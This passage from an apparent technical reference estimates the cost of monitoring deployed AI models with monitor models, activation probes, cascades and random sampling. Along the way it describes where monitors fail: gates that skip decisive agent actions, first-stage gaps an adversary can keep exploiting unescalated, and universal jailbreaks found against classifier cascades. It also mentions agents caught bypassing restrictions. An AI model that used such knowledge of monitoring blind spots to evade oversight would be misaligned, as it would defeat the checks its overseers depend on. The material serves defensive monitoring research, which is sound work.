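OpenAI has accepted costs of this kind to monitor its own staff's use of coding agents. In March 2026 it reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, was reading 99.9% of this traffic, including the agents' reasoning and tool use. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups that the monitoring system did not yet reach, so the gap was apparently an engineering problem, not a shortage of compute. OpenAI considered the most powerful models the best main monitors for the time being, and had several models, some older, check each transcript.

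If a monitor is as large as the agent and reads everything once, it adds about 100% to the FLOP used, and each further monitor of that size adds another 100%. This overhead is more manageable for internal traffic, which is presumably a small part of what a company like OpenAI handles, than for a public service.

The overhead can be lower in money because monitors mostly read, which uses chips more efficiently than writing. At Claude Opus 4.7's prices, reading an agent's reasoning costs a fifth as much as writing it. Reading the reasoning is often worth the money, since monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

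The full price of monitoring one transcript is

$$\text{cost} = p_{\text{new}}T_{\text{new}} + p_{\text{stored}}T_{\text{stored}} + p_{\text{write}}T_{\text{write}}$$

where each $T$ is a number of tokens and each $p$ is the price per token for reading new text, rereading text whose computation the provider has stored, or writing. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor by what it sees, how often it gives a verdict and how it scores what it sees. The first two largely determine the cost. If each of $n$ steps adds $s$ tokens and the monitor rereads everything after every step, it reads $sn(n+1)/2$ tokens in total, the same quadratic growth as in long audits. If the score is an average over several attempts, as in their experiments, the monitor also has to produce each verdict several times.

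The table shows the cost of monitoring an agent that takes 20 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens, of which the agent writes 500, and both the agent and the monitor run on Opus 4.7. Running the agent costs $0.68, assuming it reuses stored computation.

| How the monitor reads the transcript | Monitor's cost | Share of the agent's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | $0.20 | 29% |
| After every step, reusing stored computation | $0.44 | 65% |
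| The same, writing 250 tokens of reasoning each time | $0.57 | 83% |
| After every step, with nothing stored | $2.10 | 308% |

Waiting until the end of a run to audit it saves far more when the run is long. With 200 steps instead of 20, reading the run once at the end costs only 8% as much as running the agent, because the agent's own rereading has become so expensive. A monitor that gives a one-word verdict after every step costs 90% as much as running the agent, even when it reuses stored computation.

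Real runs vary widely in length. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested monitors on 6,282 agent transcripts. The median was about 19,200 tokens and the longest was over 221,000. Their text monitors classified each request, action or explanation, and an average transcript contained about 19 of these. The researchers assumed the monitors could reuse computation for 85% of their input. At that rate, a monitor working through the 20-step example would still do about 1.6 times the computation of reading the transcript once.

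Having a monitor write out its reasoning raises its cost by a larger proportion when it reads less text. In one of Sharma and colleagues' comparisons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked its own traffic by following written instructions. Writing out its reasoning added about 480 tokens per exchange across the two checks, which would raise the overhead from 89% to 100% at the prices of the time. The increase is modest because the average exchange was so long. If a monitor reads only a 500-token action and writes 250 tokens of reasoning, the reasoning costs two and a half times as much as the reading.

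A small monitor trained for the task can outperform a larger one that is only prompted. Sharma and colleagues' Haiku classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any version of Sonnet prompted with instructions or examples, and cost less. For a stable, well-defined list of dangers, training a small classifier is probably the better use of money. A general-purpose monitor is more useful when auditors often change what they are looking for, or when the monitor has to follow complicated work.

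### Probes

A probe is far cheaper because the watched model has already done most of the work. A linear probe on all $L$ layers needs one multiplication and one addition for each of the $d$ activations in a layer, or about $2Ld$ FLOP per token. With $N \approx 12Ld^2$ for a standard dense model, the forward pass takes about $24Ld^2$, so the overhead is

$$\frac{2Ld}{24Ld^2} = \frac{1}{12d}$$

For a model 4,096 wide, that is about 2 parts in 100,000. A developer could run almost 500 such probes, each for a different concern, before their combined arithmetic reached 1% of the model's. The relative overhead also falls as models grow, since larger models are usually wider. If depth and width grow in proportion, a model a thousand times larger is ten times wider, and the probe's relative overhead is ten times lower. For a mixture-of-experts model, the ratio is $Ld/N$, with $N$ counting only active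 parameters.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B uses 377,000 FLOP per token, while a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B uses about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as much. They calculate with 46 layers for the 27B model, which looks too few, since McDougall and colleagues' Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries for layer 53. But even doubling the probe's compute would leave it at less than a ten-thousandth of the classifier's.

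In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared how well probes, which use little compute, and standalone classifiers of several sizes detect prompts asking about biological weapons. They also tried an option in between, retraining only the last layer or layers of the watched model as a classifier. They trained every method on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, then tested them all on new jailbreaks and harmless requests.

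| Method | Illustrative overhead | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging over the whole prompt | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest classifier, which had an overhead of 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between classifiers with overheads of 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to a classifier with an overhead of 25% |

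The simple average did badly because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long prompt. The moving-average probe scores every token, smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result, so it can detect a single dangerous passage. For the third probe, the researchers ended the prompt with a question about whether it was harmful. Running the model over this extra text accounts for most of the overhead.

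Retraining more than one layer, even 16, brought no clear benefit. One layer adds about $1/L$ of a forward pass, plus the compute for any added text, so the method's relative overhead also shrinks as models get deeper. The overheads for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential. The 0.1% given for two of the probes is about 50 times the estimate from the formula above for a model 4,096 wide, so it probably includes a generous margin.

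The researchers caution that the jailbreaks in their tests came from people attacking other models, and that nobody had yet tried to attack these detectors directly. The results show that cheap detectors can match expensive ones on a fixed set of attacks, but a developer who has to stop determined attackers needs stronger evidence. The comparison may also slightly overstate how well the cheap methods do, since the smaller standalone classifiers could have improved with longer training.

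McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical problems or mental health. They trained probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B using synthetic conversations, then tested them on six other datasets, most of them containing real conversations. The probes were about as good as language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters at ranking serious conversations above ordinary ones, and used around a millionth of the compute. Their best probe scores each token twice, once for how serious it seems and once for how much weight to give it. By a rough count, this takes about 33,000 FLOP per token at Llama's width of 8,192, compared with 24 billion for a model with 12 billion parameters, which is consistent with that ratio.

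With the threshold set so that only 1% of ordinary conversations raised a false alarm, the best probe caught 43% of the serious conversations and the best language model caught 55%. The ranking does not show this weakness, which matters for a monitor on live traffic. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could safely interrupt users by itself. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations and labelled the test conversations, so the probe may have learned to detect what GPT-4o labels as serious. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably, and such examples are cheap to collect.

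More elaborate probes can do better. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built one with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, a model with 23 billion active parameters. The probe updates a running summary as it reads each token, so it can take earlier parts of the conversation into account. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new transcripts, using thresholds that allowed false alarms on at most 5% of harmless transcripts in a validation set. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model following written instructions, caught 72.7%.

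On isolated requests, the language models did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare. With the same 5% setting, the probe interrupted 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while Kimi K3 interrupted 0.03%. However, Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole instead of checking every token. Probes can also fail when the data changes, so a probe that outperforms language models on one test set may not be the better monitor on another.

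Much of the compute this probe needs goes into building it. Running Beam over the 2.1 billion tokens of training data took about 10²⁰ FLOP. Using a language model to label more than a million passages, with several calls for each, may well have taken more. But a monitor the size of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would use 10²⁰ FLOP to read about 6 billion tokens, and a service handling 100 trillion tokens every three weeks processes that many in under two minutes. For a heavily used model, it makes sense to use a lot of compute on good labels once and then run a tiny probe on every token.

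Running a probe slows a model more than the added computation suggests. Alfano and colleagues' probe adds 0.0015% to Beam's computation, estimated by parameter count. But when it shared one of the four GPUs serving Beam, with 64 people using the model at once, it reduced tokens per second by 4.8%, about 3,000 times as much. Moving activations, scheduling the probe's work and holding back tokens until their scores arrive all take time that a FLOP count leaves out. Putting the probe on a fifth GPU cut the loss to 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about 20% because the extra GPU was barely used. Several copies of Beam could perhaps share one scoring GPU, which would spread its cost.

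### Keeping the records

Auditors often need the conversations behind a monitor's records. *RTP-LLM* (2026) reports that the engine Alibaba uses to serve about 100 models processes hundreds of trillions of tokens a day. At 4 bytes per token, 100 trillion tokens take up 400 terabytes. Storing 30 days of text at that daily volume would take 12 petabytes and cost $240,000 a month, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte per month. Running a monitor over the same text once would cost $10 million a day, even at $0.10 per million tokens.

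Saving activations for a single layer, at 10 kilobytes per token, would take about an exabyte for one day's traffic, nine times the storage that Google DeepMind used for all of Gemma Scope 2. Saving one 4-byte probe score per conversation instead would take 20 gigabytes, assuming 20,000 tokens per conversation. The practical choice is to save the text and the scores, and to recompute activations only for the few conversations that somebody wants to examine. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a free software library for running probes on live models, similarly logs the probe's results and the shape of each set of activations, but not the activations themselves.

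Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool use becomes impractical. They give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. For plain text, the sums above suggest that disk space is a minor part of the problem. Their other points seem more serious. The records of one agent's work may be spread over several companies that don't share them, and privacy limits what a company should keep and for how long. When a monitor flags a case, someone at the bank has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes time and knowledge of banking.

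### The delay a monitor adds

A monitor that only checks prompts may add no delay. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a small classifier can run alongside the main model and finish before the first word of the reply is ready. Checking replies without delay is harder, because a separate classifier can't start on a token until the model has written it, so it is always at least one step behind. A probe, by contrast, can score each token while the model is producing it.

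If users see the text as the model writes it, some harmful content may get out before a monitor stops the reply. Sharma and colleagues tested this by cutting off 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts where the classifier would have stopped them. In 117 of them, the user would already have seen harmful information. Alfano and colleagues instead held back each token until a probe had approved it. With the probe sharing a GPU, the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

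Khatri gives a simple formula for the delay when a probe has to finish before the model can continue:

$$\Delta \approx m\,(t_c + t_p)$$

Here $m$ is the number of activations the probe inspects for each token, $t_c$ is the time needed to copy one of them, and $t_p$ is the time the probe takes to process it. Nothing in the formula depends on the size of the watched model, so the relative delay is smaller for a large, slow model. In Khatri's test, eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7%. But the test ran the very small GPT-2 on a laptop's processor. On a GPU, the model would take less time per token, so the same delay would be a larger share of that time.

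Probes can also run separately, without making the model wait, but a slow probe falls behind. Khatri tested one that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to write a token. When the software discarded activations the probe couldn't process in time, the model ran at normal speed but the probe missed about half of them. Making the model wait let the probe read every activation, but the model produced 53% fewer tokens per second. In vLLM, a program that serves many users in one batch, waiting for a probe on one user's request also delays everyone else in the batch.

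With agents, stopping an action often matters more than stopping a sentence, and a longer wait is usually acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that work for long periods without supervision. The monitor reviews the whole series of actions as it develops and looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, so the sessions that look dangerous are delayed the most.

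## Cascades and sampling: spending the monitoring budget where it counts

Running a probe on every token costs almost nothing, but running a large language model on every token can cost as much as the service itself. Developers can get some of the large model's judgement for much less by using a cascade or sampling. In a cascade, a cheap monitor checks all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to an expensive one, so it can stop individual harmful replies. In sampling, the expensive monitor reads a random selection of the traffic, which mainly shows how often something happens.

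### What a cascade costs

Suppose the first stage costs $c_1$ per case, the second costs $c_2$, and the first stage escalates (passes on) a share $p$ of cases. The average cost per case is

$$C = c_1 + p\,c_2$$

A cascade is cheaper than running the second stage on every case if $p < 1 - c_1/c_2$, where $p$ is the fraction of cases escalated and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs per case of the first and second stages. *CT0* (2026), a report on an AI model for cybersecurity, derives this condition for the model's fast and slow modes. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, the cascade saves money as long as it escalates less than two-thirds of cases.

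The idea is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes Google DeepMind's version, traces it to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer rejected most candidates quickly and with little computation.

Harm is rare in most traffic, so nearly all escalated cases are false alarms, and $p$ is roughly the first stage's false-alarm rate. A false alarm in the first stage triggers one run of the second stage and doesn't bother the user, so the first stage can flag cases far more readily than a monitor that blocks replies by itself. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested missed most of the serious conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1% but did substantially better at rates of 20–40%. Users wouldn't tolerate such high rates from a monitor that blocks replies, but the rates may be acceptable in a first stage.

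The first stage can be a set of fixed text-matching rules instead of a neural network. In *StepShield* (2026), such rules settled 74.2% of an agent's steps at practically no cost, and a language model judged the rest. Each judgment cost $0.0003 at the prices of GPT-4.1 mini, an older small model, so the cascade's average cost was about $0.00008 per step. When the share of rogue behaviour rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps sent to the language model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

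### How Anthropic cut its overhead

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) describes the best-documented cascade. It compares four systems for stopping Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Overhead is relative to the first system, which Anthropic rebuilt from its previous generation.

| System | Relative overhead | Serious breaks / attempts | Breaks per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
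|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads replies together with prompts | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of classifiers | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The second system was harder to break because its classifier saw both sides of the conversation, but it cost 50% more. The third system added a first stage, about a third the size and cost of the second, that escalated around 10% of traffic to the second stage. The cascade, newer models and a more efficient pipeline together cut the overhead by a factor of 5.4. The updated second-stage classifier alone cost a third as much as the old one, so the cascade itself accounts for only a factor of about two.

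The formula shows why the cascade didn't save more. With $c_1 = c_2/3$ and $p = 0.1$,

$$C = 0.333\,c_2 + 0.1\,c_2 = 0.433\,c_2$$

The first stage therefore takes 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of the spending. Even a free second stage would have saved only 23%, so the first was the obvious stage to replace.

The fourth system replaces it with a linear probe on the activations of the model it guards. With $c_1$ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the cost falls to about $0.055\,c_2$, which is 7.9 times less than $0.433\,c_2$. Cunningham and colleagues report a roughly eightfold reduction. Almost all of the remaining cost is in the second stage, so the total is now proportional to the escalation rate. Lowering the probe's threshold until it escalated 11% of traffic would roughly double the cost.

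Anthropic estimates that using the system to guard Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the first generation on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

After escalation, the system's final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of these two were more independent than those of a pair of external classifiers, and that combining the probe and classifier worked better than using either alone. In a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to break earlier systems, a probe-classifier cascade let fewer attacks through than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computation. The reduction in computation was smaller in production because more of the real traffic was escalated. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the classifier does about an eighteenth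 of the work it would do if it read everything.

Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic throughout December 2025. It escalated 5.5% of traffic and refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the cases it received. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop in refusals from the 0.38% in the original 2025 study. But the rebuilt version of that generation refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

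To test how robust the classifiers were, Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for getting past them. A break counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious break, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak (one that worked on all eight questions).

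The final system has the lowest rate of breaks in the table, but that rate is based on a single break. If the system were as easy to break as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would still have produced one break or none about 12% of the time. (This figure and later ones without a named source were calculated for this reference.) The tests also changed, since Anthropic raised the top reward and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the two cascades. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that cutting overhead 43-fold from the second system to the fourth did not make the defence noticeably easier to break.

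Even that conclusion applies only to attackers like those in the reward programme. Experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage classifier cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

### Choosing which cases to escalate

Anthropic's probe escalates the cases it scores as most suspicious. Another option is to escalate the cases where the probe is least certain. McKenzie and colleagues ranked conversations by probe score, sent the $k$% closest to the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two scores. For most of the language models they tried, this performed as well as running the model on every conversation, at a half to a third of the cost. For example, a cascade that escalated 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters did at least as well as running that model on all of them.

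This rule may not work well on live traffic. Half of the conversations in each test set were serious, so the middle of the ranking was roughly the boundary between serious and ordinary conversations. If only one live conversation in a thousand is serious, the middle lies deep among the ordinary ones, and the rule would spend the budget on cases that nobody needs to check.

Uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to where money helps. A second opinion is useful only if it is better than the first, and a confident probe can be wrong. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, therefore estimate the benefit of escalation directly. For a conversation $x$ with correct label $y$, they define its delegation value as

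$$v(x,y) = P_{\text{expert}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{probe}}(y \mid x)$$

The quantity $v$ is how much more probability the expensive monitor (the "expert") assigns to the right answer than the probe does. The correct label isn't available for live traffic, so the researchers train a second probe to predict $v$ from the activations. The cascade escalates a case when the predicted $v$ is above a threshold. They set this threshold using labelled examples so that the cascade stays within its budget with 90% confidence. The cascade can handle each case as it arrives, whereas McKenzie and colleagues' rule needs a whole batch to rank.

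In one of the paper's examples, the safety probe correctly gave a routine wrist scan report a 5% chance of being high-stakes, but the expert rated it almost certainly high-stakes. The uncertainty rule made the result worse by escalating the report. In another example, the probe passed a conversation about damaging someone's car with high confidence, and only the delegation-value rule escalated it.

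With Gemma 3 27B as the expert and a budget to escalate 35% of cases, the new rule raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the uncertainty rule. It also raised the AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, by 4.0 points. When the expert was a 1-billion-parameter model that was usually worse than the probe, the gains were 6.6 points in accuracy and 4.4 in AUROC. In that setting the new rule stopped escalating at about 35% of cases even with a budget for 80%, because further calls to the expert would have made the results worse overall. These tests again used balanced data, so gains this large may not carry over to traffic in which harm is rare.

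Pona and colleagues can also set a minimum accuracy and minimise spending, but guaranteeing that accuracy raises the spending. They required at least 80% accuracy and repeated the experiment on 500 random splits of the data. Choosing the threshold that looked cheapest on the labelled examples missed the target 43.6% of the time. Their statistical test cut this to 5.6%, but the resulting cascades escalated 45.2% of cases on average instead of 20.8%. In a third of the trials, the test couldn't certify any threshold.

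When several monitors have already scored a case, the auditor needs a rule for combining the scores. McKenzie and colleagues describe a framework by Hua and colleagues (2025) that does this under a fixed budget with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. For a given false-alarm rate, the lemma shows that an auditor catches the most harmful cases by flagging those with the highest ratio

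$$\frac{P(\text{scores} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{scores} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Hua and colleagues' framework also weighs the cost of monitoring against the cost of intervening.

When a cascade has more than two stages, the developer has to divide the budget among several thresholds. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, proves that at the best setting, the expected gain in accuracy per unit of further cost is the same at every threshold. Otherwise, the developer could improve accuracy at the same total cost by moving money from a stage with a lower gain to one with a higher gain.

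Two stages seem to be enough. Bouchard tested cascades on question answering, mathematics and coding, choosing from eight models. Two-model cascades beat the best affordable single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points, but allowing more models added at most 0.43 points and usually nothing. Cases that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the next too. Monitoring may differ, especially if the stages use different inputs, as a probe and a text classifier do.

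The second stage can also make a good first stage worse. In *CT0*'s tests on detecting refusals, the fast mode alone was nearly perfect, and the cascade scored 14.2 points below it. The same could happen to Alfano and colleagues' probe, which caught far more harmful passages than Kimi K3 did. If Kimi K3 made the final decision at that setting, no cascade of the two could catch more than the 72.7% it caught alone. Kimi K3 was better than the probe at clearing harmless sessions, so a developer might do better to give its judgement only partial weight, as Anthropic does with its classifier.

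### What the first stage misses

The expensive monitor reviews only the cases that the first stage escalates. If the first stage escalates a share $r_1$ of harmful cases and the second recognises a share $r_2$ of those, the cascade catches a share $r_1 r_2$ of all harmful cases. With $r_1$ at 80%, the cascade misses a fifth of harmful cases even if the second stage is perfect.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) measured this loss on 149 recorded agent runs, 81 of them unsafe. A gate used fixed rules to choose which actions Claude Sonnet 5.5 would audit. The paper compared an untuned gate, a gate that a language model had refined over five rounds, and no gate.

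| Set-up | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

The tuned gate cut token use by 69% and halved the false alarms, but more unsafe runs went undetected. Claude caught ten unsafe runs only when it audited every action. In five of them, the gate had skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were clicks in a web browser, which the logs recorded by element number, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five, Claude audited the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

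Reducing an audit's token use can reduce detection by a larger proportion. The untuned gate used 71% as many tokens as a full audit but caught less than half as many unsafe runs.

All of these detection rates are somewhat generous. Claude sometimes refused to read a transcript because of its harmful content, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. Refusals account for 14 of the tuned system's 59 detections, and without them its detection rate could be as low as 55.6%.

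In live use, a developer wouldn't have the full audit to compare with. The second stage's records contain only escalated cases, so they can look excellent while the first stage misses a whole category of harm. An adversary who finds such a gap can keep using it without any of those cases being escalated.

A partial remedy is to escalate a random share $q$ of the cases that the first stage considers harmless. The cost becomes

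$$C = c_1 + \left[p + (1-p)\,q\right]c_2$$

With $p$ at 5.5% and $q$ at 0.1%, spending on the second stage rises by only 1.7%. How much we can learn from these random checks depends on how common the missed cases are.

### How large a sample has to be

Let $p$ now stand for the frequency of a behaviour, meaning the share of transcripts in which it occurs. The chance that $n$ random transcripts all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to equal 0.05, which gives

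$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The number of transcripts an auditor needs does not depend on the size of the model or the total traffic. Finding a one-in-a-thousand behaviour takes about 3,000 random transcripts, whether the service handles a million conversations a year or a trillion. If the sample contains no example, the auditor can be 95% confident that the frequency is below one in a thousand.

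The table shows the cost of reading that many transcripts, assuming 20,000 tokens each, which is close to the averages for chat and agent transcripts in earlier examples. Reading one transcript costs $0.10 with Claude Opus 4.7, at $5 per million tokens, and $0.002 with a small monitor, at an assumed $0.10 per million tokens.

| Frequency | Transcripts needed | Opus 4.7 | Small monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
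| One in 1,000 | 3,000 | $300 | $6 |
| One in 100,000 | 300,000 | $30,000 | $600 |
| One in a million | 3 million | $300,000 | $6,000 |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | $300 million | $6 million |

For a one-in-a-million behaviour, the sample is 60 billion tokens. Reading it with a monitor the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.06% of that model's training compute. A service that handles 100 trillion tokens every three weeks produces this much text in about 18 minutes.

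Checking the transcripts that a monitor flags may be harder than having the monitor read the sample. Three million transcripts would contain three real examples on average. If the monitor also flagged 0.05% of harmless transcripts, the auditor would have to find those three among 1,500 false alarms, which would take 125 hours of human work at five minutes each. If the monitor recognises only half of the real examples, the auditor needs twice as many transcripts to find the same number.

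Measuring how often a behaviour occurs takes more transcripts than seeing it once. To estimate its frequency $p$ to within about 20%, an auditor needs around 100 examples, which takes about $100/p$ transcripts. With Opus 4.7, this costs $10,000 for a one-in-a-thousand behaviour and $10 million for a one-in-a-million one. Sampling is therefore a cheap way to track fairly common problems such as flattery, and to show that a rarer problem is below some limit.

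Auditors can get more from the same budget by sampling some groups of cases more heavily. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) derives the best way to do this when the aim is to estimate an overall rate. If a share $m$ of the cases in a group are expected to have the outcome in question, the auditor should check that group at a rate proportional to

$$\sigma = \sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

A group where the expected share is 50% gets about five times the checking rate of a group where it is 1%. The rule also sets a minimum rate for every group, so no part of the traffic goes unchecked. An auditor who looks at the results repeatedly as they come in needs wider margins of error, because the standard ones are valid only for a single look at a time fixed in advance.

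Sampling does not stop harm as it happens. A service with the traffic in the example above handles about 240 million conversations a day, so a one-in-a-million behaviour occurs about 240 times a day. A sample of three million would catch about three of those. To catch half of them, the auditor would have to read half the traffic. If a single instance could be catastrophic, something has to check every conversation, and a cascade is the affordable way to do it.

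Cascades and sampling work well together. If the cascade escalates a random 0.1% of the conversations that its first stage passed, that comes to about 225,000 a day. By the $3/p$ rule, one day's sample is enough to expose any kind of miss that occurs in more than about one in 75,000 passed conversations.

### Behaviours too rare to sample

Before release there is no traffic to sample, so the developer has to pay to generate transcripts. At Opus 4.7's output price, generating three million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $75,000, not including the cost of reviewing them. There are several methods for learning about rare behaviour from far fewer answers.

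Because a model can answer the same query differently each time, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even when no test answer is harmful, some queries are more likely than others to produce a harmful one, and the most dangerous queries in a large deployment account for much of the risk.

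The method converts each elicitation probability $P$ into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log P)$ and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

Here $1/n$ is the share of queries with a score of at least $\psi$. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst of $n$ queries when $n$ is much larger than the test set.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides $-\log P$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. Then $-\log_{10} P$ has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If the trend holds, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries.

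Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

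The tests covered deployments up to a thousand times larger than the evaluation, but real services handle billions of queries. The researchers expect the trend to continue at that scale, but nobody has checked. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. An attacker who adapts to the model's answers breaks that assumption, and a new group of customers may break it too.

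The forecasts need good estimates of small probabilities, which take a lot of compute to get by repeated sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

Their cheaper method is importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more likely, sample $k$ answers from this altered model, and correct for the alteration:

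$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

The function $h$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. An answer that the altered model is a thousand times more likely to give counts a thousandth as much.

The method produced estimates that matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For probabilities of around one in 10,000, 500 answers were enough, though the comparison is rough for events that rare because the 10,000 benchmark samples would contain only one harmful answer on average. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

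Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking wording changes could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one query to Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for a single wording is of little use, so an auditor should use part of the saving to test more wordings.

A probability doesn't show what the behaviour looks like, and developers often need examples to fix it. Ordinary sampling takes an average of $1/p$ answers to produce one example of a behaviour with probability $p$. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether other methods can produce realistic examples more efficiently. They generated a billion answers from the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B to learn what its rare behaviours look like, then compared methods on 21 tasks where the behaviour's frequency ranged from one in ten to one in 100,000.

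No method produced faithful examples with little compute. Writing special prompts or altering activations took little compute, but the examples differed a lot from what the model does by itself, and the match hardly improved beyond about 100,000 runs of the model. Fine-tuning the model on real examples kept improving and caught up after about a million runs, but the auditor first had to find those examples by ordinary sampling. Xun and colleagues used short answers and behaviours that a simple text search could detect, such as swearing, and they expect methods that struggle on these to do worse on harder cases.

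## More domains, languages and customers: what diversity adds to the bill

Finding no cases of a problem in 3,000 random conversations shows that it is rare across a service as a whole. But the same service may write code for a bank in London and answer patients' questions in Yoruba, and a monitor that works well for the first use may work badly for the second.

Deployment diversity means variety in how people use a model: the subject, the language, the length of the inputs, the tools the model can operate, and the instructions or fine-tuned versions that individual customers add. Each kind raises different terms of the audit bill, B + kA + cQ + mI (building, adaptation, routine monitoring and investigations).

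| Kind of variety | Terms it raises | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | k, m | A new field may need its own labelled examples, and it brings its own failures |
| Language | k, m | The same, and reviewers have to read the language |
| Input length | A, c, I | Training on long inputs costs more, and attention takes more work per token |
| Tools | k, c, I | Monitors may check every action, and investigators have to simulate the tools |
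| Customers' instructions | k, m | One customer's normal request may be another's warning sign |
| Fine-tuned versions | k, m | Activations may change, so any tool that reads them needs checking again |

B stays the same unless the auditor builds a separate tool for each use. (Sums in this section without a named source were calculated for this reference.)

### Assurance for every domain

Suppose a service covers K = 100 domains with equal traffic, and an auditor wants to rule out any behaviour that occurs in more than one conversation in a thousand. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 random conversations without an example are enough to rule out that rate on average across the service. But only about 30 of them come from each domain. If the behaviour occurred in 10% of one domain's conversations and nowhere else, the average rate would be exactly one in a thousand, so the sample can't rule out this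 case.

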